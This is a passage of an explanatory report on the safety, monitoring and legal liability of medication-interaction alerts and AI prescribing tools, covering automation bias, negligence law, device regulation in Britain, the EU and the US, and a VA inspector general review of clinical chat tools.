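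That improvement is modest, and it might not hold for new patients because the team measured it on the training data. The comparison with clinicians is also hard to interpret, because doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time and some of them probably had a good reason. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate it in patients who are otherwise fairly well, and they acknowledge that the data probably included some patients at the end of life. They did not test whether patients fared worse after the decisions they called hazardous.

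Retraining made hazardous recommendations less common but did not eliminate them. Dose limits and measurements of blood pressure and fluid define the four hazards, so a simple rule outside the AI model could block all of them whenever the record contained those measurements. The rule would sometimes block a dose that a doctor wanted, because patients with certain brain injuries need unusually high blood pressure. It could instead require a doctor to confirm the dose.

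A full safety case would also need evidence about the doctors who use the system. In Festor's later simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. If they stopped the same share of the retrained system's hazardous recommendations, about 0.3% of all its recommendations would be hazardous and still be carried out. At six recommendations a day, that is about one for every 50 days of patient care. The true figure could be higher, because the unsafe doses in the simulation were unusually easy to recognise. Festor and colleagues consider their work necessary but not sufficient, and left testing in real use for later. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, reports that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records and that unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

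### What an AI prescribing tool would need

The main hazard of a language model that recommends medicines is that it suggests a dangerous combination without mentioning the interaction. This hazard is easier to define than a wrong dose in sepsis, because testers can use known dangerous pairs. The obvious control is to run every medicine the model recommends through a conventional interaction check before anyone signs the order. The model and the check would fail for different reasons, unless both used the same incomplete medication list.

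The safety case could not assume that the doctor will catch the interactions the system still misses, because no published trial appears to have tested whether doctors do. A developer could run such a trial before launch or design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on the doctor catching them.

Monitoring has to continue after launch, and ONC's yearly test would be too infrequent for a model that its developer updates every few months. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* demonstrates a faster method on a hypothetical system that predicts low blood pressure. The method adds up small deviations over time, so a slight but lasting change eventually sets off an alarm. It tracks both the model's input data and its prediction errors.

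A blood pressure prediction can be checked against the monitor minutes later, but no such measurement exists for a missed drug interaction. Pharmacists would therefore have to review a random sample of the prescriptions that the model had passed as safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained a dangerous interaction, they would need to review about 3,000 and find none. They would also have to judge each prescription before seeing the model's answer, because seeing it first might lead them to miss the same interactions.

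## Who is responsible when an alert is missing?

The clinician who signs a prescription is responsible for it, even if the software should have given an alert and didn't. Hospitals and suppliers can share responsibility, but British law makes it hard for an injured patient to claim against a software supplier. Europe's highest court has classed interaction checks as medical devices, while American law excludes most of them from that category.

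### Prescriber, hospital or supplier?

Professional bodies put most of the responsibility on the prescriber. After Paula Hughes's death, the Royal Pharmaceutical Society told the coroner that software does not replace professionals' "personal responsibility and accountability" for prescribing (*Regulation 28 Prevention of Future Deaths Report for Ms Paula Doreen Hughes*, 2025). It pointed out that staff had opportunities to catch the error without digital help. The Royal College of Physicians took a similar view after Chloe Burgess died, and added that commercial suppliers choose the reference material behind their alerts.

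Suppliers say hospitals are responsible. Before a trust starts using its system, Oracle Health holds workshops where the trust's experts tailor the alerts to the way their staff work. Trusts often change the settings later, sometimes without Oracle Health knowing. Differences in how hospitals work are a good reason to let them adjust alerts, but a weaker reason to supply an important check switched off, because a hospital that never considers whether to switch it on will go without it.

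The coroners wanted changes to both the system and individual behaviour. Field, who investigated Hughes's death, wrote to the hospital, the supplier, the medicines regulator and NHS England. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society partly agreed with her. It wanted suppliers to build in alerts for unacceptable duplicates and thought this would need national oversight.

Researchers who study how people work with machines doubt that reminders to be careful will do much. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment were told to double-check, but seldom did when an alert failed. Prescribers also can't tell from a general warning which order to worry about. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, a doctor would have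 to check all 892 orders without an alert to be sure of finding the dangerous one.

Holding people accountable may work better than warning them. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that participants made fewer errors from over-relying on automation if they expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. The finding supports keeping prescribers accountable, but it comes from a laboratory task. Doctors already know they are accountable for their prescriptions, so reminding them after a death may add little.

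### The "liability sink" argument

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability for AI, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine.

1. An AI system recommends a treatment, and the clinician can only accept it or replace it with a decision of her own. NHS England's guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.
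2. The clinician cannot properly judge the recommendation. A system that recommends insulin might be less accurate for some ethnic groups, for example, and she may know nothing about the data its developers used.
3. If the patient is harmed, suing the developer is difficult and expensive, so the patient sues the clinician and her employer instead.

The third step depends on a gap in British law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. But software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Act. Even if it did, the patient would have to identify the defect in a system that few people understand.

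Under vicarious liability, an employer normally pays for an employee's negligence. Lawton and colleagues object that this still requires finding the clinician at fault. They suggest designing AI tools to predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that clinician and patient can decide together. That might reduce commission errors, but it would not help with an interaction the tool left out of its predictions.

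The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, funded the work of Lawton and colleagues, and Lawton declared an interest as "a potential liability sink". The society now makes the same case to government. Patient Safety Learning's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) summarises the society's warning that doctors could be fully liable if they follow a wrong AI suggestion. The society wants the law to treat AI tools as products, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

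### Why the clinician may not be liable

A clinician is liable only for her own unreasonable conduct, not for every mistake the software makes. Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the practice must withstand logical analysis.

In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers, applied these principles to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Clyde & Co explains in its commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), that a doctor who reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong can argue that she was not negligent. The firm also says that an NHS trust is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective tool, because it has a duty to its patients that it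 cannot pass to anyone else.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would shift more of the burden to institutions. She argues that doctors have a duty to use or follow an AI tool only if their institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice. She also argues that courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose records under its control. For example, a hospital that deleted its alert logs should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

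This reply is convincing about who pays, because the trust usually will. But a claim based on a clinician's negligence can still damage her career and health, even when the trust pays. Some patients may also go uncompensated, because they may have nobody to sue successfully if the doctor and the trust both acted reasonably and the software doesn't count as a product.

There is no body of cases on negligence and medical AI, according to Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck*, so it is uncertain how courts will apply these principles. Doctors could also face claims for not using a good tool. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who ignores an AI system that finds tumours effectively. By the same reasoning, a hospital might have to justify leaving an effective alert switched off.

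Parliament may close the gap in product law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 and expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027. Its consultation paper, *Product liability*, proposes that software and AI systems should count as products however suppliers deliver them. It also proposes that courts could presume a defect, unless the producer disproved it, where a claimant faced exceptional difficulty in finding evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already counts software as a product, and member states must implement it by 9 December 2026.

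### What would an injured patient have to prove?

Suppose a doctor prescribes clarithromycin to a man on simvastatin, no alert appears, and the man suffers kidney damage. To win a negligence claim, he must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused his injury.

A claim against the doctor would be fairly strong, because the interaction is well known and easy to look up. Berz notes that courts use clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice and expect a doctor who departs from them to explain why. A claim about Burgess's combination would be harder to make, because the standard reference did not connect ivabradine with either of the other drugs. The patient's claim against the doctor is therefore weakest when the danger is obscure, which is also when an alert would be most useful.

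If he sues the hospital because its alert was broken, he also has to show that a working alert would probably have prevented the mistake. Lyell and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of his chances. When the alert failed, students missed 778 of every 1,000 dangerous orders. The table shows how many they would have missed in other circumstances, and what share of the 778 misses each would have avoided.

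| What the hospital should have had | Orders missed per 1,000 | Share of the 778 misses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A working alert that prescribers override 8.3% of the time | 83 | 89% |
| A working alert that prescribers override 45% of the time | 450 | 42% |
| No alerts at all | 491 | 37% |

"Probably" means more than 50%. If doctors followed correct alerts as often as the students did, the patient could show that a working alert would have made the difference. If doctors overrode 45% of correct alerts, the rough estimate for statin alerts in Leuven, the hospital could argue that the doctor would probably have ignored the alert. An argument based on reliance alone, that the hospital would have been safer with no alerts than with unreliable ones, would fail in both cases.

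In deciding a claim, a court would consider the doctor's evidence and how she had responded to similar alerts, as well as these percentages. English courts can sometimes find for a claimant whose injury had several causes if the negligence made a material contribution to it. Clyde & Co report that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this couldn't apply to harm from AI.

In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a patient on an antidepressant had a stroke after a Michigan pharmacy supplied a cold medicine that interacted with it. The pharmacy chain had advertised that its computer system would detect harmful interactions. The system detected this one, but pharmacy staff overrode the alert and dispensed the medicine. The state's appeals court held that the chain had voluntarily taken on a duty of care by installing the system and advertising what it could do.

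The decision binds only courts in Michigan and concerned an alert that appeared, not one that was missing. But it suggests that an organisation can increase its responsibility by encouraging people to rely on a check. A supplier that promised to catch every dangerous interaction would find it harder to argue that clinicians should not have trusted its system.

### Is an interaction check a medical device in Britain and Europe?

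The Royal College of Physicians probably overgeneralised when it told the coroner in the Burgess case that prescribing software and its application are "currently not regulated". In its 2017 *Snitem* ruling (C-329/16) on hospital software made by Philips, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a particular patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, even though it does not act on the patient's body. Functions that only store or transmit data are not medical devices.

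The Court was interpreting a directive that Britain had implemented in its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Those regulations are still the basis of British device law, and the ruling came before Britain left the EU, so it still carries weight in British courts. A check that compares a new order with a patient's medicines closely fits the Court's description, unlike a reference work that lists interactions without using any patient's data.

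The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices as well as medicines in Britain, could have clarified this when Field wrote to it about Hughes's death. But its reply, *Prevention of future deaths Reg 28 Paula Doreen Hughes* (2025), deals almost entirely with warnings on paracetamol packaging and in leaflets. Hughes's clinicians knew that co-codamol contains paracetamol, so clearer packaging would probably not have helped. On the software, the agency wrote only that NHS England would use lessons from the case in commissioning ePRaSE, the test for hospital prescribing systems. It did not address whether the software was a device.

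Oracle Health made a narrower claim than the College. It said that no specific government or NHS rules or guidance cover duplicate checking, which could be true even if the check is a device. Device law requires a manufacturer to show that a product is safe for its intended purpose, but it doesn't require a hospital to switch on every function. Which functions to switch on is for the hospital to decide in its own clinical risk assessment.

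Device law could do more about silent failures. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to monitor their devices in use, investigate serious problems, fix them and inform customers, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). A supplier that treated its interaction check as a device would have to look for faults like the VA's wrong drug identifiers. However, independent bodies assess only medium-risk and high-risk devices. Much standalone software in Britain falls into the lowest class, where manufacturers assess their own products.

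The EU is stricter. Its current device regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least the medium-risk class, so an outside body normally has to assess it. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs such an assessment counts as high-risk. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

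An ordinary interaction check probably falls outside the AI Act because it follows rules that people wrote. A language model built to recommend medicines for particular patients would probably be covered. The Act's duties for medical devices did not yet apply in late 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

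### The American exemption

Congress took most interaction alerts out of device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the test. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
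2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The agency lists interaction and allergy warnings among its examples of exempt software, if they also meet the fourth condition. It recommends that interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it does not seem to apply to a system such as Doctronic's in Utah once that system renews prescriptions without a doctor.

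FDA considers automation bias under the fourth condition, and its definition includes omissions, or "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician would have too little time to review the reasons. But the condition gives little protection against a missing alert, because when a check finds nothing, the doctor usually has no recommendation whose basis she can review.

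The agency recommends in its guidance that software show when patient information is missing, corrupted or unexpected. This could help by showing that an interaction check couldn't identify a medicine. The guidance isn't binding, though, and such a message would not have exposed the VA's wrong identifiers, because they looked valid.

In January 2026, FDA relaxed its approach to software that makes a single recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency had treated a specific treatment recommendation as a reason to regulate the software and warned that a single answer could cause automation bias, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note*. Under the new version, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

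One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. These inputs do not include the patient's other medicines. Software with only those inputs could recommend clarithromycin for a man taking simvastatin, and a clinician who reviewed the reasons for the recommendation might not notice the danger.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. The title of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider them more than minor in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and find it unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment first. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it with the current version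 on 29 January.

Exempt software may still have to meet other rules. Federal certification requires interaction checks in ordering systems but does not set a minimum list of interactions. A certified system can therefore miss an interaction that the prescriber expected it to catch.

### AI chat tools at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In Europe and the United States, whether medical device law covers a piece of software depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore fall outside the law even if doctors use it for clinical work. In that case, the organisation that provides the chatbot to doctors has to manage the risk.

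*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 memorandum from the VA's inspector general, reported that the VA had authorised two chat tools for use with patients' health information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to the memorandum, the VA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of using them, and the officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with its patient safety centre.

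The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. VA leaders had compared the tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text, such as a draft of a patient's medical record, while a search engine finds links to existing pages. The VA required testing, monitoring and human oversight for an AI tool that drafts notes from clinical visits, but not for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work.

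The inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising records. A summary that leaves out a medicine can hide an interaction from the next doctor who reads it. VA OIG cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 3.5% of relevant sentences were missing and 17% of those omissions were major, or about six major omissions per 1,000 relevant sentences. The study did not test the VA's own tools, so their rate may differ.

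The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which records the tools had helped write. If a chat tool left a medicine out of a summary and a patient was harmed, staff might have reported a medication error without knowing that AI was involved.

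The department's response to the January memorandum resembled the professional bodies' position on alerts. According to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, a spokesman said that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and that VA staff always make the decisions about care. His statement does not cover how anyone would discover that a tool had misled them.

By June, the VA had accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations in full and the other in principle. It plans to define how staff may use chat tools in clinical care, test and monitor the tools, and add AI to its safety reporting system. The target date for all three is April 2027.
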